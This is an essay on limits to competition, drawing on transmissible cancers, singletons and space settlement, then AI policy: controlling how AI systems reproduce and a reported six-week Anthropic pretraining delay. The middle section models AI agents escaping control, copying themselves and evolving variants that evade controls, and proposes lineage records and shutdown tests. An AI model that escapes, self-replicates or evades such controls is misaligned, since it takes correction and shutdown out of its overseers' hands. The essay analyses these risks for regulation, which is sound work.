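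A successful tumour usually kills its host and dies with it, but a few cancers can spread to new hosts. Dogs pass one on when they mate, and its cells all descend from a dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread another by biting each other's faces. These tumours have become parasites whose lineages can outlive any host.

Animal bodies are good evidence that trillions of cells that could compete can restrain each other for decades. But selection among animals produced these controls over hundreds of millions of years, as animals with poor controls left fewer offspring. A singleton would have no such history, and no rivals to take its place if its controls failed. Its founders would have to design good controls from the start or correct them before a failure spread.

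Restraint among cells also makes a body a stronger competitor. Its cells can specialise as muscle or nerve, which lets the body eat single-celled organisms. Better policing of cells makes larger bodies possible. Elephants have far more cells than humans but don't get cancer more often. One reason may be that elephants have about twenty copies of TP53, a gene that helps damaged cells destroy themselves, while humans have one. However, most of the elephants' extra copies are incomplete.

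The ultrasocial institutions in Turchin and colleagues' simulation had a similar effect on states. Coordination can therefore move expansion up a level, from cells to bodies or from communities to states.

This complicates Bostrom's argument about local powers. Competition between countries works against a tax that protects hobbyists, because the tax slows a country's growth, but it may help spread a ban on robbery or civil war, because the ban saves resources. Only restraints that protect something valuable but make a group less competitive need a singleton.

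### Limits on competition and the advantage of defence

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures, at least, would require substantial limits on competition, despite the risks. He was thinking mainly of agents with locust-like values. Possible limits include a ban on creating such agents and enforced restrictions on settling space, reproducing, or building up weapons.

One commenter on the talk thought the danger was smaller. Objects in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever reaches resources first may be able to defend them with a small fraction of what they hold. The commenter thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage, and inferred that ignoring the locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value.

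The calculation treats the loss as total if attackers have the advantage and as zero if defenders do. But even if defenders have the advantage, the locusts could still reach unclaimed galaxies first. If they claimed a third of everything this way, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 47 percent. The discussion also raised the possibilities that the most efficient structures in space would be easy targets, or that someone could set off a chain reaction that destroyed resources for everybody.

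The commenter accepted that serious limits would be necessary if attackers had the advantage, or while nobody knew which side had it. A strong advantage for defenders would also make limits harder to enforce later, because others couldn't easily stop a settler that broke the rules after fortifying a star system. Any limits would therefore have to take effect before the settlers left.

### Controlling how AI systems reproduce

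According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems to remain "absolute and complete", so that selection cannot favour systems that escape it.

A small leak doesn't always lead to a growing population, though. Suppose each escaped agent makes half a successor on average before someone removes it. Its line will then make one new copy in total, on average, before it dies out. If one new copy in a thousand has a change that lets it spread freely, each escape has about a 0.1 percent chance of leading to such a variant. If each agent makes 0.9 successors, its line makes nine copies on average and the chance is about 0.9 percent. With a thousand escapes a year, we would expect about one dangerous variant a year in the first case and nine in the second.

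Imperfect control can reduce the danger a lot, but only if it keeps the numbers of both escapes and copies low. It would fail quickly if agents could rewrite themselves so well that useful changes were common.

Rana and Singh want regulators to begin by checking whether a system could become an evolving lineage at all. Their assessment covers five properties:

- The system can copy itself or start new instances.
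- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or merging.
- Some versions do better than others, for example by earning rewards or evading controls.
- It can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots.

These are roughly Lewontin's conditions with copying and access to resources added. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and other heritable parts. They could not release a system that acquires cloud computing by itself or deploys itself without supervision. They would also have to be able to revoke each variant and to pass shutdown tests they had specified in advance.

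These rules are more practical than a demand for absolute control, which would require supervising every copy of every downloadable model. Individual companies and countries could adopt them without waiting for a world authority. But most are yes-or-no requirements, so a regulator can't use them to judge how much copying or variation is dangerous. Measuring the number of successors per agent could help. Rules that apply only to some developers also leave the others free to go faster, so competition can still work against the careful ones.

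### A six-week delay at one company

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace on the same Saturday in September.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

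The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only 2 to 3 days, and considers this a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and its rivals were not obliged to wait.

A simple race shows how little one company can do by waiting. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability after 12, 13 and 14 months. If only the leader waits six weeks, the second company gets there first, and the capability arrives one month later than it would have. If only the second company waits, the date doesn't change. If all three wait, the capability arrives six weeks later.

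Acting alone only partly explains the small estimate. Anthropic also agreed to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland predicts that this shorter wait, if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The delay therefore depends heavily on which activity the companies restrain and how often. Even an agreement among all of them might achieve little if it covered only one round of pretraining.

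The estimate also covers only timing. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's next model will be safer or harder to steal, which was the purpose of the delay, or whether other companies will follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then become interested in them too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic tries to stay ahead to have this influence, and that doing so also makes its rivals race faster.

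An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, partly to verify promises to slow down. Anthropic committed to this, but Amodei concedes in the same essay that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

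It is also unclear how much restraint the parties would accept. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause now to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

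Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. An agreement among the leading companies could slow everyone down while protecting their lead. To avoid such concentration, the AI Futures Project's plan would spread power across more companies and countries while delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Spreading power would reduce the danger of a single authority, but more parties would have to keep the agreement, and one fast developer outside it could set the pace for the rest.
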